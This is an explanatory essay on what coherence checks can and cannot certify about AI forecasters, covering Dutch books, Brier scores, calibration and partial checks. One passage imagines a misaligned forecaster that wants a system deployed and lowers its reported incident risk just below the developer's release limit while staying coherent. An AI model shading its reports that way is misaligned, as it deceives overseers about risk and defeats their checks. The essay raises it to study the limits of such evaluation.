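# What coherence across related questions can and cannot certify about an AI's beliefs

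## What it means for a set of forecasts to be coherent

A set of probability forecasts is coherent when at least one probability distribution fits all of them. A forecaster that gives a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 percent chance of no rain tomorrow is incoherent, and anyone can detect this before tomorrow without knowing anything about the weather. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked on it between the world wars as a standard for a rational person's beliefs. It can now also be used to test language models that answer forecasting questions. From here on, a forecaster is any system that reports probabilities for events, usually a language model, and the evaluator is whoever tests it and decides whether to rely on it.

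### Forecasts that nobody can grade yet

We usually judge a forecaster by waiting to see what happens. That works for next month's inflation figure but not for a question about 2036, which somebody may have to act on today. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a search for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The search found little useful evidence, partly because many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge and partly because the facts needed to check the precise ones could be hard to find. Language models are also difficult to test on past questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) explains that an evaluator who does not know what was in a model's training data cannot safely use such questions, since the model may have read the answers.

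Another option is to have a better forecaster grade the answers. Until recently that meant a skilled human, but that choice is getting harder to defend. According to the survey *AI forecasting in 2026*, the language model GPT-4.5 still trailed "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, in October 2025, with an error score of 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems whose accuracy it could not statistically distinguish from the superforecasters'. The superforecasters last supplied predictions in 2024, so the comparison rests on extrapolation. The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having a team of ten professionals compete against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval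 Summer 2026 Results*, puts the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.26 (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

These results mostly concern ordinary questions of the form "will X happen?". In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) agrees that AI now equals or beats top humans on those, but reports that its ability on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") is still unproven. Alexander adds that AI systems did significantly worse on them when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. Even so, a human expert who disagrees with one of the best systems about an ordinary question no longer has much reason to assume that the system is wrong.

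A consistency check needs neither the outcome nor a better forecaster. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes the method for cases where both are unavailable. In the paper's example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup has to give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. If the model gives 40 percent for the group stage, the evaluator knows before the tournament starts that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which. The check works the same way over any time horizon, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applies one to forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead.

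### Probabilities as prices

Treating each stated probability as a price helps measure how incoherent a set of forecasts is. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster gives the Democrats a 60 percent chance of winning a presidential election and gives the Republicans 60 percent as well. The forecaster must then be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and to do the same for a Republican ticket. A bettor who sells the forecaster one of each collects $1.20. The two parties cannot both win, so the bettor pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents, or the full $1.20 if a third candidate wins.

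A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, made at the forecaster's own stated probabilities, that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that each bet alone has an expected value of zero by the forecaster's own probability for that event, and that only the combination guarantees a loss. De Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists.

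An event is anything a question asks about, such as "the Democrats win". An atom is one of the most specific mutually exclusive outcomes that the questions distinguish. In the election, the atoms are a win by the Democrats, a win by the Republicans and a win by anyone else. A bet of stake b on an event with stated probability p costs bp and pays b if the event occurs, so the bettor gains b(1 − p) or loses bp. A negative stake means selling the ticket instead of buying it. Andrews and Sarkar define the arbitrage profit as the largest gain the bettor can guarantee whichever atom occurs, using stakes whose sizes add up to no more than 1. In the election, the bettor sells half a unit of each ticket and gains 0.10 if either party wins, so the arbitrage profit is 0.10.

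Andrews and Sarkar show that the profit also equals the distance from the stated forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single forecast. Moving both 60% forecasts to 50% makes them coherent. This changes each by 0.10, and no smaller change would work. When the forecasts are already coherent, the distance and the profit are both zero. Nobody actually trades against the model, and the "profit" only measures how badly its forecasts fit together.

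Such a measure makes sense only if the forecasts should be consistent with one another. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) therefore suggests giving the model one fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

### An example with four atoms

Take two questions about an AI system that its developer has not yet released. Let D be the event that the system is deployed this year and R the event that it causes a serious incident this year. R can happen without D, for example if something goes wrong during internal testing. The two questions distinguish four atoms, and the forecaster believes the following:

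| Atom | Probability |
|---|---|
| D and R | 0.32 |
| D without R | 0.28 |
| R without D | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.32 |

The probabilities of the atoms add up to 1, and we can calculate the other probabilities from them. Deployment covers the first two atoms, so P(D) = 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60. An incident covers the first and third, so P(R) = 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40. The probability of an incident given a condition is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the condition, so P(R given D) = 0.32 / 0.60 = 0.533 and P(R given not D) = 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20. The average of these two, weighted by the probabilities of deployment and non-deployment, must equal P(R), and it does: 0.60 × 0.533 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.40.

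A developer deciding whether to release the system will care most about the gap between 0.533 and 0.20, but deployment may not cause all of that gap. The system might be deployed mainly when a rival is close behind and everybody is cutting corners, in which case some of the extra risk comes from the rush. Alexander makes the same point about elections. A party may win because the economy is already bad, and then a bad economy after its victory is weak evidence about its policies.

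Four atoms can be combined into fourteen events, excluding the impossible and the certain ones. A forecaster that calculates all fourteen probabilities from the table cannot contradict itself, but one that answers each question separately can easily do so. Suppose it gives R a probability of 0.40 and "D and R" a probability of 0.45. A bettor can buy a one-dollar ticket on R for 40 cents and sell it a one-dollar ticket on "D and R" for 45 cents. The R ticket pays out whenever the "D and R" ticket does, so the bettor gains at least 5 cents on the two tickets, an arbitrage profit of $0.025 per ticket.

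The check could find an incoherence here only because the evaluator asked a third question. If the evaluator had asked only about D and R, any two numbers between 0 and 1 would have passed, because some distribution over the four atoms fits every such pair.

### Accuracy, calibration, honesty and alignment

If the forecaster gives all fourteen answers from the table and passes the coherence check, an evaluator would like to conclude much more than that the numbers are consistent with each other.

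Coherent forecasts need not be accurate. A second forecaster might be certain that both deployment and an incident will happen, giving the first atom probability 1 and the rest 0. Its fourteen answers agree perfectly and its arbitrage profit is zero. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent, which is coherent whatever one asks it. Measuring accuracy requires outcomes, and the standard measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the year ends with no deployment and no incident, the first forecaster scores (0.60² + 0.40²) / 2 = 0.26 on the questions D and R, and the second scores 1, the worst possible. If both events happen, the second scores 0 and the first scores 0.26 again. A poor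 forecaster can therefore score well on one year's outcomes, and it takes many resolved questions before the Brier score is good evidence of skill.

A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, the events to which it gives probability x happen about a fraction x of the time. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster that gives rain a 75 percent chance before each rainy day and a 25 percent chance before each dry day is coherent if it gives "no rain" the remaining 25 and 75 percent. But it isn't calibrated, because it rains on all of its 75 percent days. A forecaster that says 50 percent every day is calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

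Foster and Hart split the Brier score into a calibration part, which measures how far each stated probability lies from the actual frequency on the days that received it, and a refinement part, which measures how much outcomes varied among those days. The 75/25 forecaster has a calibration part of 1/16 and a refinement part of 0, for a total of 0.0625. The 50 percent forecaster has 0 and 0.25, for a total of 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the uncalibrated forecaster is much better, because it sorts the days perfectly even though it gives them the wrong probabilities. Foster and Vohra's procedure produces calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, with no knowledge of meteorology, so Foster and Hart want evaluators to test expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

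An honest report matches what the forecaster believes. Neither honesty nor accuracy guarantees the other. A sincere dogmatist is honest, however wrong its forecasts are. A report can also be coherent without being honest. A forecaster that believes the table above could tell the evaluator that all four atoms have probability 0.25. P(D), P(R) and P(R given D) would then all be 0.50, and these answers would be coherent even though none of them matched the forecaster's beliefs.

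Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency tests might help to expose lies, on the assumption that it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. That is plausible for a person improvising under questioning. It is less plausible for a forecaster that computes its answers, since the false table takes no more arithmetic than the true one. (Whether a language model has beliefs for its reports to match is a question in its own right. Andrews and Sarkar claim only that coherence is a property of a model's responses.)

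Unlike a coherence check, the Brier score gives a forecaster a reason to be honest. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) cites Brier's remark that his score could not be "gamed". Suppose the forecaster believes P(D) = 0.60 and reports q. It expects a score of 0.60(1 − q)² + 0.40q², which equals 0.24 + (q − 0.60)². The second term is zero only at q = 0.60, so any other report gives a worse (higher) expected score. Reporting 0.50 raises it to 0.25, and reporting 0.90 raises it to 0.33. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The incentive works only if somebody eventually learns whether D happened and the forecaster cares about its score more than about any other effects its report might have.

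The second condition raises the issue of alignment. A misaligned forecaster is one whose reports serve an aim other than informing the evaluator, but it may still report honestly. Suppose it wants the system deployed, and the developer has announced that it will cancel the release if P(R given D) exceeds 0.60. The forecaster believes this probability is 0.533, which is low enough for release, so it reports the whole table honestly. If the developer lowers the limit to 0.50, the forecaster reports 0.45 instead, though its beliefs and aim haven't changed. It moves 0.05 of probability from "D and R" to "D without R", lowers its figure for R to 0.35 to match, and passes the check again. Andrews makes the more general point that a model that satisfies every axiom of expected-utility theory acts on some definite set of beliefs and some definite goal, but "both could be terrible".

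## What a Dutch-book check rules out, and whether good beliefs must pass it

By de Finetti's theorem, a forecaster passes a Dutch-book check exactly when at least one probability distribution fits all of its answers. Andrews infers from this equivalence that once a set of answers has passed, no other rationality test of the same answers can fail it, so an evaluator who wants to find more incoherence has to ask more questions.

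It is harder to say whether a good forecaster has to pass a Dutch-book check. Philosophers have two main arguments that it does. One is that incoherent beliefs expose their holder to a sure loss of money, and the other is that some other set of beliefs would be more accurate whatever happens. The accuracy argument is better, but neither shows that incoherent beliefs are always bad, and nobody has the time to make their beliefs about hard questions fully coherent.

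### Why the theorem holds

The proof is geometric, and two of the questions about the unreleased AI system can illustrate it: R, a serious incident this year, and "D and R", a deployment and an incident. At the end of the year, each is either true (1) or false (0), so each atom gives a pair of numbers. The pair is (1, 1) if the developer deploys the system and an incident happens, (1, 0) if an incident happens without deployment, and (0, 0) if no incident happens. Plotted on a graph, these three pairs are the corners of a triangle.

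Any distribution over the atoms gives each corner a weight, and the probabilities it implies for the two questions are the weighted average of the corners. The weighted averages of three points fill the triangle between them, so a pair of forecasts is coherent exactly when it lies in the triangle, edges included. With more questions, the graph needs more dimensions, and the triangle is replaced by the corners' convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove this equivalence for any finite list of events and credit it to de Finetti.

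The forecaster believes R has probability 0.40 and "D and R" has probability 0.32, and the point (0.40, 0.32) lies in the triangle. The incoherent answers from the earlier example give the point (0.40, 0.45), which lies just outside it.

If the forecasts lie in the triangle, no Dutch book exists. The forecasts are then a weighted average of the corners, so each ticket costs its average payoff. For any set of bets, the bettor's gains average zero under the same weights, so they cannot all be positive.

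If the forecasts lie outside the triangle, we can construct a Dutch book by finding the triangle's nearest point, here (0.425, 0.425). The bettor's stake on each question is the nearest point's value minus the forecast. The stakes are 0.025 on R and −0.025 on "D and R", so the bettor buys a small ticket on R and sells an equally small one on "D and R". The line from the forecast to the nearest point makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the line from the forecast to each corner, so the bettor gains at every corner. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) uses angles like these to prove the theorem, because the sign of the gain at a corner depends only on the angle. The bettor gains 0.02625 if an incident happens without deployment and 0.00125 otherwise. Multiplying the stakes by 20, so that their sizes add up to 1, raises the guaranteed gain to 0.025, which is the arbitrage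 profit we found before.

The theorem covers only bets that lose in every atom, so a coherent forecaster that gives probability zero to a possible event can still accept a bet that it might lose and cannot win.

### Two measures of incoherence

The arbitrage profit is the answer to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Let p₁ to pₙ be the stated probabilities, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses stakes b₁ to bₙ and a number t, and makes t as large as possible subject to two conditions:

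- b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ) ≥ t for every atom j
- |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

Every linear program has a "dual", a second program with the same answer. Here the dual is to choose a probability for each atom so as to minimize d, the largest gap between a stated probability and the one that the atoms imply. The smallest possible d is the distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent ones.

Andrews and Sarkar prove that the two answers are equal, and their argument can be read as a game. The bettor picks stakes, and an opponent picks a distribution over the atoms to keep the bettor's expected gain low. If the bettor moves first, the opponent does best by picking the single atom that is worst for the bettor, so the bettor gets the arbitrage profit. If the opponent moves first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the forecast furthest from the opponent's distribution and gains that gap. The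 opponent therefore picks the distribution whose largest gap is smallest, and that gap is the distance. The minimax theorem implies that the order of moves makes no difference, so the profit equals the distance.

Andrews and Sarkar asked a language model how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. The model gave 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The forecasts for the two smaller ranges add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the forecast for the full range. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each smaller range and sell a third of a ticket on the full range. The payoffs cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps 0.0334 / 3 = 0.0111.

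The dual proves that no other bets do better. Raising the forecasts for the parts by 0.0111 and lowering the one for the whole by 0.0111 makes the forecasts coherent, so the profit cannot exceed 0.0111. The model had answered 14 questions about this stock, but the best set of bets uses only three of them, so the evaluator also learns which answers to examine. The dual also rules out rounding as the explanation. The model reported four decimal places, so rounding moved each forecast by at most 0.00005 and could not have produced a profit larger than that.

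Total stakes are limited because a bettor who can double every bet can double the profit. Paleka and colleagues prevent this differently, by treating the forecaster as a market maker that changes its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q earns log q − log p if the event happens and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Their measure is the largest total profit a trader can guarantee by moving the prices.

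Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to X and 0.6 to not-X. At fixed prices, the bets from the election example guarantee a profit of 0.05. Against the market maker, a trader does best by moving the price of X to about 0.449 and the price of not-X to about 0.551. If X happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first trade and gains 0.117 on the second. If X doesn't happen, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The guaranteed profit is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as their threshold for failing a check.

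The two numbers are in different units, so it means nothing that 0.01 is smaller than 0.05. The difference between the measures shows up when we compare several pairs of reports:

| Reports for X and not-X | Arbitrage profit | Logarithmic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | infinite |

Shrinking the excess from 0.10 to 0.01 divides the arbitrage profit by ten but the logarithmic measure by about a hundred, so the logarithmic measure penalizes small noise less. It penalizes errors near 0 and 1 much more. A forecaster that says 0.89 for X and 0.01 for not-X has in effect given not-X a probability of both 11 percent and 1 percent. Anyone buying insurance against not-X would care much more about that difference than about the difference between 50 and 60 percent. Paleka and colleagues reject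 linear measures because such measures score the two cases the same. Their objection seems right for rare disasters, but the arbitrage profit is easier to interpret, since it is how far the forecasts would have to move to become coherent.

Paleka and colleagues also handle conditional questions by cancelling any trade on "R given D" if D doesn't happen. If the forecaster gives P(D) = 0.60, P(R given D) = 0.533 and P(D and R) = 0.45, the first two numbers imply 0.32 for the third. The logarithmic measure comes to about 0.018, so the forecaster fails. They also measure how many standard deviations the answers lie from those of an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports frequencies.

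### Incoherent forecasts are needlessly inaccurate

The forecaster that gave 0.5 to X and 0.6 to not-X could have done better without knowing anything more about X. If it had reported 0.45 and 0.55, its squared errors would have added up to 0.605 instead of 0.61 if X happened, and to 0.405 instead of 0.41 if X didn't. One forecast dominates another when it has a better score whatever happens.

The summed squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that turns out true. If the forecast lies outside the convex hull, the nearest point of the hull is closer to every corner. By Pythagoras' theorem, or a slight extension of it, moving the forecast to that point reduces the summed squared error by at least the squared distance moved. Here that squared distance is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

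De Finetti knew this result and thought of the score as a penalty in money. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, describes a version in which a miser gets a dollar for reporting two probabilities and has to pay back the Brier score. A miser who reports 0.6 for a claim and 0.2 for its negation pays back 10 cents if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false. Reporting 0.7 and 0.3 would have reduced those payments to 9 and 49 cents. Joyce's contribution was to remove money from the argument. Joyce argues that a Dutch book shows at most that incoherent beliefs are imprudent, whereas someone who wants to know about the world should care about accuracy for its own sake. If another set of beliefs is certain to be more accurate, a person has a reason to give up their present ones even if nobody ever bets.

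The argument depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose we add up the absolute errors instead of the squared ones. Then the reports 0.5 and 0.6 score 1.1 if X happens and 0.9 if it doesn't, and so do 0.45 and 0.55. No pair of reports dominates any other by this measure, because the two possible scores always add up to 2. Joyce proposed a list of conditions that any reasonable measure should meet and proved dominance for every measure that meets them. Maher replies in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them.

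Later work relies on a simpler condition, that the score should be strictly proper, which the Brier score is and absolute error is not. Predd and colleagues calculate that someone who believes an event to degree 0.60 expects an absolute error of 0.48 from reporting 0.60 and 0.47 from reporting 0.65. Reporting 1 lowers the expected error further. They prove that for every continuous, strictly proper score, added up over the questions, each incoherent forecast has a coherent one that dominates it, and no forecast dominates a coherent one. The second result matters because there would be little point in becoming coherent if coherent forecasts could also be dominated.

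Strictly proper scores are now the usual choice in arguments of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) proves dominance under much weaker conditions than requiring the total score to be a sum of separate scores for each question. A sceptic can still ask why a measure of accuracy has to be proper, even if a score used as an incentive should be. An evaluator has less reason to worry about this, because the evaluator wants a score that rewards honest reports. Under any such score of the kind Predd and colleagues consider, an incoherent forecaster could have given a coherent forecast that scores better whatever the answers turn out to be.

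### The argument from betting

The Dutch-book argument is older, and it tries to reach the same conclusion from what a person would pay for bets. It has four premises:

1. If you believe an event to degree p, you should regard p dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens, whether you are buying or selling.
2. If you regard several bets as fair, you should regard all of them together as fair.
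3. If your degrees of belief break the laws of probability, some set of these bets loses you money whatever happens, and if they obey the laws, no such set exists.
4. It is irrational to have beliefs that make a sure loss look fair.

The third premise is de Finetti's theorem, and nobody disputes it for finitely many events and bets. People have attacked all the others.

The bets a person accepts need not reflect their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which. They can reasonably be 50 percent confident in it while knowing that 50 cents is not the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if it is true. Someone who is very confident may also refuse a large bet for fear of losing, or a tiny one because it isn't worth the trouble. Buying and selling at the same price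 aren't equally attractive either, since the seller gets the money now and pays later. The encyclopedia credits a subtler problem to Brian Hedden. If you believe to degree p that an event will happen, you should regard selling the ticket at p as fair only if you also believe to degree 1 − p that it won't. But the requirement that these two degrees add up to 1 is one of the laws of probability that the argument was supposed to establish.

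A common reply is that if incoherent beliefs lead even someone who cares only about money and values each dollar equally into a sure loss, the defect must lie in the beliefs. According to the encyclopedia, it might lie in the combination of those beliefs with those preferences, and the same beliefs might not harm someone who wanted other things.

Bets that are each fair may also be unfair as a package. Suppose you have four dollars and need two for the bus. You might risk two dollars on either of two bets, but not on both, because losing both would leave you without bus fare. To avoid this problem, the bets would have to pay in units whose value adds up, and money doesn't work that way for most people. Small stakes reduce the problem, but then the bets again aren't worth the trouble. This objection matters because most Dutch books need several bets. Against the forecaster that gave R 0.40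 and "D and R" 0.45, neither ticket alone guarantees the bettor a profit.

Finally, nobody has to accept the bets. An incoherent person can refuse to gamble, or may never meet a bettor able to exploit the mistake. Such a person might even make money. If somebody sells the forecaster above a ticket on R for 40 cents and buys one on "D and R" from it for 45 cents, the forecaster gains at least 5 cents. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and notes that one could use it in a parallel argument that everybody ought to be incoherent. He avoids this conclusion by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Coherent people can then also accept sure gains when offered them, and only incoherent people accept sure losses.

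Defenders of the argument often say that the Dutch book only illustrates an inconsistency, and that the lost money is incidental. On this reading, which goes back to Ramsey, an incoherent person values the same option differently depending on how it is described. Suppose the developer will cancel the release if the chance of a serious incident is above 0.42. If it asks the incoherent forecaster about R, the answer is 0.40 and it goes ahead. If it asks about "D and R", the answer is 0.45, and it cancels because R must be at least as likely as "D and R". The decision depends on which question the developer asks, and refusing to gamble doesn't help because no bet is involved.

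This is a good reply for cases like that one, but it doesn't cover every kind of incoherence. A person who is only 95 percent sure of Fermat's Last Theorem breaks the laws of probability if those laws require certainty in every necessary truth. Yet this is a single opinion about a single statement, and it isn't clear what it conflicts with. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes calling a person incoherent only if the bets would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The argument for the basic laws of probability survives this change. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) argues that the whole approach fails because it judges beliefs by the choices they lead to. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* maintains that the Dutch-book argument is worth more than most of its critics think, but doesn't claim that everyone must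 accept its conclusion.

According to the encyclopedia, the argument shows that incoherence is a defect in how someone evaluates options, provided that their beliefs guide their evaluations as the premises assume. It doesn't show that merely having incoherent beliefs is irrational. An evaluator can accept this limit because it is testing a model's answers and needn't call them beliefs. If a developer is going to act on the model's forecasts, those forecasts guide choices, which is the condition the argument needs.

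### Nobody can check everything

Even someone who accepts both arguments has to admit that full coherence is out of reach. Consider the statement that the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi is 7. It is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so if coherence requires certainty about mathematical truths, the only coherent probabilities are 0 and 1. A sensible person who cannot do the calculation would say 0.1. Someone who says 1 in order to be coherent will be wrong nine times in ten on questions of this kind, which is no improvement. In this case, the probability should follow the evidence, even though that makes it incoherent.

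Forecasts about ordinary events raise a similar problem when there are many of them. The time to solve the linear program grows only polynomially with the number of events and atoms, but the number of atoms can grow exponentially with the number of questions. Andrews and Sarkar sort each day's stock return into four ranges, so one day gives 4 atoms and four days give 256. A hundred unrelated yes-or-no questions give 2¹⁰⁰ atoms, or about 10³⁰.

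No known method checks coherence quickly in every case. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, cites the established result that the problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of other problems that also have no known method that is always fast. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 1 to each of a thousand complicated statements. Its forecasts are coherent only if all the statements can be true together, and deciding that is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. If the forecasts are coherent, though, somebody who has found a distribution that fits them can prove it quickly, because n forecasts never need more than n + 1 atoms with positive probability.

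An evaluator can fall back on partial checks. Dragonevskiy considers bettors who may bet on at most k related statements at a time. With k = 2, they can exploit inconsistent probabilities for X and not-X. With k = 3, they can also exploit inconsistent probabilities for two statements and their conjunction. For any fixed k, the number of groups of k statements grows only polynomially with the number of questions, so the evaluator can check them all. For example, a hundred questions contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

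A forecaster can pass every check on two statements at a time and still be incoherent. Suppose it gives 0.40 each to "D and R", "D without R" and "R without D". These events exclude each other, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. Any two add up to 0.80, so a bettor limited to two of the statements cannot guarantee a profit. All three add up to 1.20. A bettor who sells the forecaster a third of a ticket on each, where a full ticket pays 1, collects 0.40, pays out at most 0.333 and keeps at least 0.067.

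The choice of checks matters as well as their size. Paleka and colleagues use ten, each linking two to four questions. They point out that a forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything passes the checks on negation, on paraphrases and on whether conditional forecasts average out correctly. It also passes four of the others. For instance, giving D, R, "D and R" and "D or R" each a probability of 0.5 is consistent if D and R always occur together. The forecaster's answers become inconsistent only when somebody also asks about "R without D", which should then have probability 0, or checks that P(D) times P(R given D) equals P(D and R), since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

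Repairing some contradictions improves accuracy even if the evaluator hasn't found them all. Dragonevskiy extends the result of Predd and colleagues to partial checks, showing that if forecasts violate some set of partial constraints, moving them to the nearest point that satisfies those constraints lowers the squared error in every possible outcome.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a more ambitious answer to the problem of limited time. It is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Each day, as more proofs come in, the reasoner posts a price for each statement, and computer programs trade at those prices. Each program has only polynomial time to decide on the day's trades. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

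A logical inductor can be open to a Dutch book on any particular day, but it cannot have a pattern of mistakes that a fast program could exploit forever. Its probabilities become coherent in the limit, and until then it can assign probability 0.1 to a remote digit of pi having a particular value without violating the logical induction standard. So a theory of good reasoning need not require coherence at every moment. The standard is of little direct use for testing a language model, because it concerns an endless sequence of days, and a finite batch of answers can neither confirm nor refute that the model meets it.

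### Being nearly coherent

Even if perfect coherence is impossible, moving closer to it is better in one specific sense. De Bona and Staffel have shown that if an incoherent forecaster moves its forecasts in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones, every step makes them both less incoherent and more accurate, whatever the outcome.

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, accepts this but shows that the nearest coherent forecast can be the wrong one to adopt. Suppose Joshua knows that a coin has a 20 percent chance of landing heads, but he believes to degree 0.2 that it will land heads and also to degree 0.2 that it will land tails. The nearest coherent beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5. Adopting them would lower his summed squared error from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands, and his guaranteed loss per unit staked from 0.3 to zero. But because he knows the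 chance of heads, he should keep his 0.2 for heads and raise tails to 0.8, even though this would make him less accurate than before if the coin landed heads.

The repair can also lead to worse decisions. Konek gives Joshua a choice between an option worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and another worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. With his belief of 0.2 in heads, he picks the second, which has an expected value of 4.6 against 3.8 for the first. Moving to 0.5 makes him immune to Dutch books, but he then switches to the first option and loses 0.8 in expected value, calculated with the original 0.2.

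The same thing can happen to the forecaster that gave R 0.40 and "D and R" 0.45. The nearest coherent pair is 0.425 for each, which implies that an incident can happen only if the developer deploys the system. The forecaster doesn't believe that. According to its own table, R was already right and "D and R" should have been 0.32. An evaluator that simply moves the answers to the nearest coherent pair therefore raises the good forecast and lowers the bad one by too little. This repair is guaranteed to reduce the total squared error, but rereading the evidence could reduce it much more. It is therefore best to treat a Dutch book as a reason to look again at the questions involved.

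### Intervals instead of single numbers

Part of the trouble comes from requiring one exact price at which the forecaster will both buy and sell. Peter Walley's theory of interval probabilities drops this requirement. The forecaster states a lower probability, the most it would pay for a ticket, and an upper probability, the least it would sell one for. At prices between the two, it doesn't have to trade, which answers some of the objections to forcing people to bet.

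Dragonevskiy restates Walley's condition for avoiding a sure loss: at least one coherent set of exact probabilities must fit inside all the intervals. Suppose the forecaster gives R an interval from 0.35 to 0.45 and "D and R" one from 0.40 to 0.50. These intervals pass, because 0.42 for both would be coherent. If the forecaster lowers the interval for R to 0.30 to 0.38, they fail. A bettor can then buy a ticket on R for 38 cents, sell one on "D and R" for 40, and gain at least 2 cents.

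Intervals also show how much a set of forecasts leaves open. If P(D) is 0.60 and P(R) is 0.40, then P(D and R) can be anything from 0 to 0.40. Calculating these bounds, which Walley calls "natural extension", takes two more linear programs, one for each end. A forecaster that has thought only about D and R separately can honestly report the whole range, whereas it would have to invent a number if it were required to give just one.

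However, intervals make the check very easy to pass. A forecaster that answers "between 0 and 1" to every question can never suffer a sure loss, but its answers give the evaluator no information. An evaluator that accepts intervals therefore also has to reward narrow ones, and it then needs a way to tell whether the forecaster had good grounds for narrowing them. Checking coherence cannot determine this, because any single distribution inside the intervals will pass.

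## Why coherent forecasts can be false

When a forecaster passes a coherence check, at least one probability distribution fits its answers, but that distribution may be inaccurate. Every distribution over the possible combinations of outcomes passes, so infinitely many inaccurate sets of forecasts pass along with an accurate one.

A small check also rules out little. Forecasts for R (a serious incident this year) and "D and R" (a deployment and an incident) are coherent if the second is no higher than the first, which is true of half of all possible pairs. A forecaster that picked both numbers at random would therefore pass half the time.

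Adding questions makes a coherence check harder to pass for a careless forecaster but not for a dogmatic one. A forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent can answer any number of questions coherently by deriving each answer from that outcome. Andrews and Sarkar note that a model that had memorized the actual stock returns would also have an arbitrage profit of zero. The check therefore cannot distinguish a forecaster that knows the actual returns from one that is certain of absurd returns.

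### Learning the wrong lesson

A coherent forecaster can fail to correct itself as evidence comes in, because its beliefs about what one observation implies for the next can also be bad. *Inductive prior* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a forecaster that considers every sequence of coin flips equally likely. This forecaster cannot discover that a coin is biased, and after thirty heads in a row it still gives the next flip a 50 percent chance of heads. A forecaster using Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record, is also coherent but can discover the bias. It would give the next flip a 31/32 chance of heads, or about 97 percent.

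A coherent forecaster can even update in the wrong direction. Suppose it is certain that exactly twenty of forty AI systems will cause a serious incident, and it considers every group of twenty equally likely. If each of the first ten systems causes an incident, it expects exactly ten more among the other thirty, so it lowers its forecast for the eleventh from 1/2 to 1/3. Laplace's rule would raise it to 11/12. If the first twenty systems all cause incidents, the forecaster becomes certain that none of the remaining twenty will.

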